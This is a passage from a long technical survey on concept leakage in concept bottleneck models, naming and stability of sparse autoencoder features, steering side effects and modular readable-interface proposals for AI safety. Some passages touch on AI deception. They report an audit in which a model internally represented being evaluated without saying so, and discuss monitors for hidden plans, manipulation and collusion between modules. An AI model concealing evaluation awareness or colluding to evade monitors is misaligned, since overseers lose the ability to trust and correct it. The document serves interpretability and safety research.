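Someone who knows two of the true labels can be sure of the answer when the labels agree, but has to guess at random when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, which limits accuracy to 75% and the AUC to 0.875. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A network trained on the two true labels reached exactly these limits, while the concept bottleneck model had an AUC of 0.999.

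The two named dimensions must have contained the missing concept, and Mahinpei and colleagues confirmed this by predicting it from each dimension separately, with an AUC of about 0.75. Each dimension still predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Even when all three concepts had labels, each dimension predicted the other two with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, although the concepts were independent.

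Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare dimension without a name to capture whatever the list left out, but it didn't reliably do so. Its AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. That average is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 means that a dimension carries the concept with its sign reversed, so the spare dimension may have worked in some runs. But the named dimensions still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, only slightly lower than before.

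Finally, they tried concept whitening, a method that makes the dimensions uncorrelated and rotates the axes so that each named dimension is highest for examples of its concept. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, and they named dimensions for "1" and "2" but not "3". The latent code passed all the method's own purity tests, but the researchers could still predict any of the three concepts from any dimension.

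This is partly because uncorrelated dimensions can still depend on each other, like the cosine and sine of an angle. Also, each "dimension" in this network is a set of activations, all of which the second network receives, while the purity tests use only a single number that summarises the set.

Leakage can also mislead people about the world. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. The model's confidence in "increased tremors" could predict the disease very well even if tremors and the disease were hardly correlated in the data.

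### Why a confidence carries more than its concept

A network that answers a yes-or-no question divides the possible inputs with a boundary. Its confidence depends on which side of the boundary an input lies and how far from it. Only the side represents the concept, so the distance is extra and can leak information about whatever varies with it.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset that illustrates this clearly. It has four groups of points, and the concept is whether a point lies in the upper or lower half of the plane. The table shows the centre of each group and the confidence, assuming confidence is the logistic function of height.

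| Height | Concept "upper" | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | no | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.88 | 1 |

Each concept value goes with both answers equally often, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the answer, but knowing the confidence reveals it. In the experiment, where the points were scattered around these centres, a simple classifier given the confidences was right 86% of the time.

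No one trained this first network to help with the answer, but its confidence preserves part of the layout of the data because it's a smooth function of the input. With the digits, its confidence in "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to separate odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

Labels therefore guarantee that a dimension predicts its concept about as accurately as tests on similar data show, but not that it encodes nothing else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that a dimension could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective, as long as the concept can be predicted from it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a dimension named "young" that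 also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps to predict the answer "male".

High accuracy doesn't rule this out. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on a version of Shapes3D, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right. But when the researchers replaced the confidences with the true labels, the second model's accuracy fell 67 percentage points short of what those labels allow, while the first model lost no accuracy. Concept accuracy usually counts any confidence above 0.5 as a yes, so it can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. The second model's answers evidently depended on such differences.

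### Alignment with a person's concept

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask what it would take for a name to carry over from a person's concept to a machine's dimension. They imagine a person who has a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's dimensions. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which dimension moves, and gives it that name. They call a code aligned if every dimension that is supposed to be interpretable has the form

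$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\,N_j\big),$$

where *G*<sub>π(j)</sub> is the one concept that dimension *j* stands for and *N*<sub>j</sub> is independent noise. No other factor may affect the dimension. In addition, turning the knob up must always move the dimension in the same direction, on average.

They prove that the requirement about other factors is equivalent to disentanglement, in the sense that each dimension depends on only one factor. The requirement about direction makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. For example, a dimension could take the values 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 4 for the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest. It depends on size alone, so it is disentangled. But few people would call it "size", because a rise from 1 to 2 means the object grew by two sizes, while a rise from 2 to 3 means it shrank by three.

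Like the choice of factors, alignment depends on the user: a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

To define leakage, Marconato and colleagues take an answer *Y* that depends only on factors the named dimensions are not supposed to contain. Leakage is how much the named dimensions *M* improve the best possible prediction of *Y*:

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y|M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)].$$

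The second term scores a predictor that gets no input and uses only how common each answer is. When the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, that predictor scores −1 bit. A predictor that is right 69% of the time, and assigns its answer a probability of 0.69 each time, scores −0.89 bits. So the dimensions named "4" and "5" leaked at least 0.11 bits out of a possible 1.

Marconato and colleagues prove that Λ is zero if the named dimensions contain no information about the other factors, so an aligned code doesn't leak. They also argue for the converse, that zero leakage implies no such information, but that step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. If a "size" dimension contains an object's vertical position but *Y* depends only on its horizontal position, Λ is zero even though the dimension isn't pure. A single test can therefore reveal leakage but can't rule it out. The converse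 does hold if Λ is zero for every answer definable from the other factors.

Their example from dSprites shows how leakage can arise despite full labels. An encoder learns shape and size from images in which the object is always in the centre. In later images the object is near a corner, and the "shape" and "size" dimensions predict which corner better than chance. Position never varied during training, so the encoder didn't learn to ignore it.

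### Thresholded concepts

If the trouble comes from graded confidences, one possible fix is to round each of them to yes or no. When Lockhart and colleagues did this, accuracy dropped from 86% to 50% on the four groups of points, and from 67% to 51% in their version of the digit experiment, which leaves out 3s and 4s.

But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. In another of their datasets, every point with one of the answers came from a region where the concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer. A classifier got 99.7% right with graded confidences and 52% with rounded ones.

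As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues switched off random neurons, rounded the resulting confidence, repeated this many times and averaged the votes. This brought accuracy back to 95% on the ambiguous data and left it at 50% on the digits. But the averaged vote is again a graded number, and inputs near the boundary presumably get more divided votes than inputs far away. The method should work well only if the inputs near the boundary are the ambiguous ones.

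Even when concepts are rounded, a large number of them can carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of digit images with random planes and treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a "concept". The table shows how well these meaningless concepts separated odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Rounded | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
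| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Even the true labels of these concepts carry some information about the digit, so the rounded column does not quite show leakage. It does show that good answers are poor evidence that the concepts on a long list are the relevant ones.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues say it does by definition if the second network learns from the true labels, and they measured close to zero leakage in such models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says leakage still happens with yes-or-no values, but less.

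Both can be right, because a rounded reading can still be systematically wrong. Suppose half of all cats and half of all dogs in a set of photographs have a visible tail, and the network misses one dog's tail in five but never a cat's. It detects a tail in 50% of cats and 40% of dogs, so its readings contain some information about the species, although the true labels contain none. A second network trained on the true labels cannot learn this pattern, but a person who compares the readings for cats and dogs would be misled.

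### Designs that limit leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores for leakage. Concepts-task leakage compares how much a network's reading *ĉ*<sub>i</sub> tells us about the answer *y* with how much the true label *c*<sub>i</sub> does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Interconcept leakage applies the same kind of comparison to pairs of concepts. Using these scores, the team found that raising λ reduces leakage but never to zero, and that training often fails when λ is above about 10. Removing concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a second network too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, apparently because the first network then has to do part of the second network's work.

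Newer designs don't necessarily leak less. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept as a vector, and 0.108 for one that represents each concept as a probability distribution. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so reading the concepts doesn't show what the answer is based on. These figures come from one random seed.

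Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compare ten designs and credit four with protection against leakage. (Their survey reverses a finding by Mahinpei and colleagues, reporting more leakage with rounded concepts than with graded ones.) One of the four, GlanceNets, combines a VAE with concept labels and rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. This is a sensible response to the dSprites example, where it would ideally reject the objects in the corners.

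Almudévar and colleagues address the problem more directly. Ordinary training requires the dimension to predict the concept, and they also require the concept to predict the dimension. For a yes-or-no concept, their penalty pulls the dimension towards 3 for every "yes" example and towards −3 for every "no". Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 then helps to mask the small differences that remain.

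To test this, they left some factors off the list of concepts and measured how much the code reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond what the named concepts already explain. For factors that help predict the answer, the table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with their version at its strictest setting. CIFAR-10 contains everyday photographs, CUB contains photographs of birds, and AwA2 contains photographs of other animals.

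| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Strict | Correct answers, ordinary | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, both models identified every named concept perfectly, but the ordinary one got most of its correct answers by using information unrelated to any of the names. It also retained information that didn't help it answer, including enough to remove 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position. The strict version removed all of this extra information for the rendered images but hardly any for CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied data. This is a serious limitation because people most need the method for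 photographs.

### The case for some leakage

The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% is also the best argument for tolerating leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to adopt. The paper describes a benign form of leakage, in which the extra information is separate from the part of the code that encodes the concept, so correcting a concept by hand leaves the extra information intact.

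He trained a model on CUB with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed dimensions. During training, he also replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalised wrong answers, which pushes the second network to use the named dimensions. The model identified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and the two identified the concepts about equally well. For each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in the model's second network included, on average, 4.3 of the leak-free model's top five. Two leak-free models trained with different seeds shared an average of 4.5.

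Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense such a model is less interpretable, since it does as well on the usual measures. This is a fair challenge to people who use "interpretable" loosely. But for anyone who reads a dimension as a measurement, the model is less interpretable if the reading changes when the concept does not. Moving the extra information into unnamed dimensions could help with that, and seems better than hoping the named ones will encode only their concepts by themselves.

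A person who reads the 22 named numbers sees only part of what determines the answer, and the other 500 have the same naming problem as any unsupervised code. The similar concept accuracy (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939) doesn't show that each of the 22 encodes only its named concept, because Parisini and colleagues found very different amounts of leakage in models that identified every concept correctly.

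## Names for features found inside language models

Researchers name features in language models in the same two steps they use for the dimensions of a β-VAE. An unsupervised method extracts a list of numbers, and then a person or a program labels each one based on examples. The lists are much longer for language models, often tens of thousands of entries, and nobody has a list of true factors to check them against.

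A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, an activation has 768 numbers. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts, so naming them directly tends not to work well. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept a direction in the 768-dimensional space instead of its own axis. This can work if only a few concepts are present at any one token.

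### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual procedure. One runs the language model on a large body of text, records the activation *x* of each token at a chosen layer, and trains an encoder and a decoder to reproduce it:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

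Each entry of *f*(*x*) is a feature. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero (this is called ReLU), and a feature is active if its value is above zero. Each feature has a column in *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which is its direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

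where *S* is a penalty on activity, such as the sum of the feature values, and λ sets its weight. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

Leask and colleagues used eight sparse autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The average number of features active per token was only 35 to 44, depending on the autoencoder.

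### How the features get descriptions

People usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, with the relevant tokens highlighted. This is too slow for 98,304 features, so another language model often names them instead. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of passages that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked it for an explanation that fit them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also scored such descriptions. For each feature, they took 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not, and tested how well the description distinguished the two sets. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. The test only checks whether a feature is active, so it would miss any extra information in how strongly the feature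 is active. Much of the leakage in concept bottleneck models came from this kind of information.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies the same approach to images. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. It then names each feature with the best-matching word from a large vocabulary and trains a concept bottleneck model on the named features. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but the names are again guesses made after the autoencoder is trained.

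### What sparsity adds

Sparsity is an inductive bias, and it can settle some of the choices that the impossibility theorem leaves open. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and never occur together, so that every activation is (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the autoencoder's axes were turned by 45 degrees, each activation would need two numbers of size 0.71 instead of one of size 1. The sizes would then add up to 1.41 instead of 1, so the sparsity penalty on this sum favours the original axes.

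But the same penalty can favour features that combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can learn one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two features. An autoencoder with nine features can learn one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, their sum has length 1.41. The combined feature therefore incurs a penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for the two separate features.

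This happens even when colour and shape are independent, so it differs from the problem Träuble and colleagues found in VAEs trained on correlated data. The larger autoencoder has no feature for "blue", so a person looking for one would have to combine three features.

Sparsity also can't separate concepts that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

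### When the answer is unique

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general condition for when concepts are unique. It extends the result of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, which required each set of concept values to produce exactly one observation. The new condition also covers cases with randomness, such as Gaussian noise in the activations.

The condition is essentially the same. Any rule for converting one set of concept values into another must fit both the allowed distributions and the allowed generating maps. If only reordering and rescaling fit both, the concepts are unique up to order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar also need some technical conditions, including one on the noise. Without the noise condition, some of the variation that comes from the concepts in one model could come from noise in another.

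They use this condition to rederive a classical result in dictionary learning, the older field from which sparse autoencoders descend. Suppose that

- each activation is a weighted sum of concept directions,
- at most *s* concepts are present at once, and every combination of *s* concepts can occur, and
- any 2*s* of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

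Then the directions are unique up to order and scale.

The number 2*s* comes from comparing two codes that each have at most *s* active concepts. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*s* directions that equals zero. Independence rules this out, so every activation has only one such code. The directions can be found because each combination of *s* concepts fills a flat *s*-dimensional piece of the space, and two pieces that share exactly one concept meet only along that concept's direction.

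Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the independence condition, so they lack this guarantee, although one can check afterwards whether a trained dictionary (the full set of feature directions) meets the condition. With 40 active features and 768 numbers, 80 directions can easily be independent, and randomly chosen ones would satisfy the condition. The other assumptions seem harder to meet, because real text doesn't contain every combination of concepts and sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately. Even if all the assumptions held, training would have to find the best solution.

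Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of how training can fail. There are two concepts, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two features. One feature responds equally to both concepts and produces (0.5, 0.5) each time, while the other is never active. Neither a small change to the encoder alone nor any change to the decoder alone reduces the error, so training can get stuck there. They also show that, with more features than concepts, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering any true concept. They propose tying some features to known directions, which helps a lot but requires having those directions in advance.

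### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose tested how much of this matters in practice. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed differed. They paired up the features of the two runs to make the directions in each pair as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

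Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders that used ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. The degree of seed dependence therefore varies with the setup, as it did with VAEs.

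A feature can have a good description and still not reappear in another run. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, and its description, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to describe.

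The citation feature's name may still be accurate, since the feature responds to those citations whether or not another run finds it. The instability is a bigger problem for claims that a model lacks a feature. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. If a third of one run's features are missing from eight others, failing to find a feature for deception is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

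### Making the features more stable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two autoencoders with the same dictionary can encode the same activation differently. A dictionary of four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), illustrates their construction. The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and also equals the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly, but they share no active features. If the four features had names, the two autoencoders would label the same token with entirely different names.

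Nelson and colleagues prove that such a dictionary exists by constructing one with all its directions squeezed into a small subspace. The proof doesn't imply that trained dictionaries look like this, but it does show that comparing dictionaries isn't enough, so the researchers also compare which features are active.

They then prove a positive result. Let *D* be the dictionary and *z* a code that uses only features active in one or both of two observed codes. The main condition is that

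$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some small δ. Roughly, features that the data brings together must have nearly perpendicular directions. The plane fails badly, because the code (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1) has a *Dz* of exactly zero. If the condition holds, features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the reconstruction error is low, two training runs must give nearly the same dictionary and codes. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the team found that one assumption was too weak and repaired it.

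They tested three changes, adding each to the previous ones. The first let features take negative values, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed in 2025, so that opposites no longer needed separate features. The second added a penalty that pushed the directions of interacting features towards right angles, which gives what the team calls an identifiable sparse autoencoder, or iSAE. The third replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions on Pythia-160M, followed by the overlap in active features, meaning the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. DINOv2 is an image model. In the simulated data, the true directions were random.

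| Method | Similar directions, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 | Overlap, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.113 |
| With negative values | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.487 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.487 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.997 |

Each code has 40 active features, so an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of them match between runs, and 0.631 means about 31. This improvement is useful, but on the language model it came entirely from allowing negative values. The new penalty lowered the overlap there, although it helped on DINOv2. The five-step encoder was almost perfectly stable on simulated data but worse than plain TopK on both real models, which the team attributes mainly to the difficulty of training it. The simulated data contained negative values by design, so TopK was bound to do badly on it.

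More stable features weren't noticeably better at capturing concepts that people had specified in advance. On a standard test of this with Pythia-160M, all four methods scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Features made of other features

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error because they carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the one with 768. Other features increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had, often in a finer or combined form.

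The team looked for combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

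So "Einstein" is a reasonable name for the feature, but the feature isn't a basic unit, and its parts may not be either. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions and, like the first, was trained to produce sparse answers. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they suggest choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

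### Detecting a concept and changing it

People also use features to steer a model, by raising a feature's value and letting the model continue from the altered activation. Someone who raises a feature named "past tense" would naturally expect to change the tense and little else. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether that assumption holds in *From Isolation to Entanglement*.

They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). One sentence, labelled active, present, positive and science, was "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could set how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together. They left the language models,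 Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on their activations.

The features looked well disentangled by the usual scores. Most were sensitive to only one concept (high DCI disentanglement), and a simple probe could recover all the concepts from them. But each concept was spread over many features (low completeness), and adding more features kept helping substantially until there were at least ten. Probes trained on labels identified the concepts much better than any autoencoder, and Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts to look for are already known.

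Most methods, including the probes, did worse once the correlation between the concepts exceeded 0.5. The exception was the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between the activations of paired sentences. Its scores held up until the correlation reached 1, when no method could tell the two concepts apart without further assumptions.

For steering, the team picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in training. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how much every concept had changed. Each probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so a change in several probes isn't just confusion between them. Selectivity compares the intended change with the side effects:

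$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target's log-probability}|}{\text{sum of the absolute changes for values of other concepts}}.$$

The table shows the average over concept values, with the best value in brackets, when the correlation in the training data was only 0.1.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
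| Sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |

At a selectivity of 0.30, the side effects add up to about 3.3 times the intended change. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each typically changes by roughly 0.4 times as much as the target. A few features did much better. Raising the correlation to 0.9 made little difference overall, though the sparse shift autoencoder's average on Pythia rose to 0.62. Correlated training data therefore can't be the main cause of the side effects.

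The side effects were predictable. When the team steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (*R*² between 0.93 and 1.00). Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint. For example, if raising "science" increases positive sentiment by 2 units and raising "past tense" increases it by 1, raising both increases it by 3. The features don't interfere with each other, but each also changes things its name doesn't suggest.

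A name can therefore fit what a feature detects and still mislead people about what the feature does. GPT-4o-mini writes its descriptions from passages that activate a feature, so they are evidence only about what the feature detects. The size-and-brightness code showed the same gap between what a dimension measures and what changing it does. In a language model, the gap can also arise because later layers process the altered activation. Even a feature that represents only "science" could raise positive sentiment if those layers associate the two.

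Setting a feature to five times its maximum is also a drastic change, and gentler steering might have fewer side effects. The sentences were much simpler than ordinary text, and there were only four concepts. These are good reasons not to take 0.30 as typical of other models, but they don't justify inferring clean control from a high disentanglement score, since that inference failed here even under simple conditions.

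### The case for using imperfect names

Some of the criticism is about uses that sparse autoencoders were never best suited for. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to use them "to discover unknowns", accepts that they may be less effective than other methods for acting on known concepts. But a probe needs labels, so somebody has to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had listed, such as an unexpected cause of bias in a model or an unknown predictor of a disease. Researchers can then check the suggestion by other means. The name "position" was a suggestion of this kind in the chest X-rays.

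I think this is a strong argument for discovery, and it asks little of the names.

 Monitoring asks more of them, because a wrong name can cause missed warnings or false alarms.

Imperfect names can still be useful for monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a language model's own neurons instead of autoencoder features, because they consider neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They chose neurons partly by their automatically generated descriptions. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

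A newer method describes an activation directly in prose, without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. The team supported these findings with independent methods. Such checks matter because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the two models could in principle learn wording that rebuilds the activation well but misleads a human reader.

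The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to list everything inside a model. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems during 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

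One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less and monitoring their activations directly becomes more urgent. Lindsey also sees a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

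## How far a label on an interface can be trusted

Monitoring a trained network requires deciphering a format that nobody designed. Several safety proposals instead involve building a system from separate modules that communicate only in a predesigned format that people can read, so that no module can pass a hidden plan or computation to another.

### The case for readable interfaces

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research plan from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests combining simpler systems that people understand instead of training one large black box. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and accepts that a useful system will need some. But it says the builders should know where the Magic is, and the parts should not "leak", meaning that by default nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. *A Response to Conjecture's CoEm Proposal*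 describes small modules that communicate in clearly defined ways. In its example, the developers deliberately don't train the coordinating language model on code, so it has to request programs from another module in plain English, which a person can read.

*Inherently Interpretable Architectures* proposes giving each module a specific function so that people can trace an output back through intermediate results. It also argues that people should read the computation directly, because an AI that explains it to them might deceive them. If a module computes on a readable graph, an attempt at deception should show up in the graph. One starting point it suggests is the discrete autoencoder, a relative of the VAE whose codes can take only a fixed set of values.

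In an essay on "open agencies", Drexler assigns planning, criticism and action to different models. The models send each other plans as descriptions instead of hidden activations, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Very capable models could fill any of these roles, so the design doesn't depend on keeping the models weak.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 version of the idea by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, does limit the parts. It proposes modules with restricted abilities, permissions, audit logs and typed interfaces, which fix the kind of message a module may send. Testers could then check each module against a narrow contract. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system might behave less predictably than a single model, but they still expect it to be easier to govern, provided that the modules communicate only through legible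 channels and somebody monitors those channels for manipulation and collusion.

Boundaries inside an AI system are useful because they give an operator somewhere to intervene, and a log of messages gives an auditor something definite to examine. But if the messages are learned numbers with names attached, the auditor also depends on those names being accurate.

### The argument against relying on the labels

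Suppose an encoder passes ten numbers to a controller, and someone has named one of them "size". The argument against relying on that name goes as follows.

1. Training on unlabelled data doesn't determine which dimension follows which factor.
2. A person who inspects a dimension sees it in only a few settings and looks only for factors that come to mind.
3. The controller receives the exact number, not the word "size".
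4. So the label sets no upper limit on what passes through the number.

The conclusion is correct, but it depends less on the impossibility theorem than one might expect.

### What a person adds by looking

Theorem 1 applies to a learner that receives only observations. A person looking at decoded images already knows what size and position are, the kind of information the theorem excludes. In the 45-degree example, no statistical test on the images could distinguish the two models, but anyone viewing a traversal of the entangled code can see the object grow and move at the same time.

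Inspection is therefore a form of supervision. A person's judgement that only the size changed along a row of pictures resembles the training pairs that differ in a single factor, and enough correct judgements could in principle show that a name is accurate. Suppose the encoder exactly reverses the decoder, and a person confirms, from every starting point, that no dimension except the first changes the object's size. Size then depends only on the first dimension, so that dimension's value depends only on size.

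So someone who wants to trust a "size" reading should mostly examine the other dimensions. In the code where *z*<sub>1</sub> was size plus half the brightness, the traversal of *z*<sub>1</sub> looked perfect, and the problem appeared only in the traversal of *z*<sub>2</sub>, which made the object shrink.

The theorem means a label isn't guaranteed to be right, but it doesn't show that most labels are wrong. Finding out whether a particular label is wrong requires testing the trained model it belongs to.

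### How much inspection covers

A fairly thorough inspection might use five starting images, ten dimensions and eleven steps per traversal. That makes 550 pictures, less than 0.1% as many as dSprites contains. If a dimension doesn't match its label for one starting image in twenty, five randomly chosen starting images will miss the problem 77% of the time.

Checking more settings can fix this part of the problem. If about 300 random settings produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, at least for settings drawn in the same way. That is a manageable amount of work, yet Marconato and colleagues complain that researchers often judge concepts by looking at a handful of examples.

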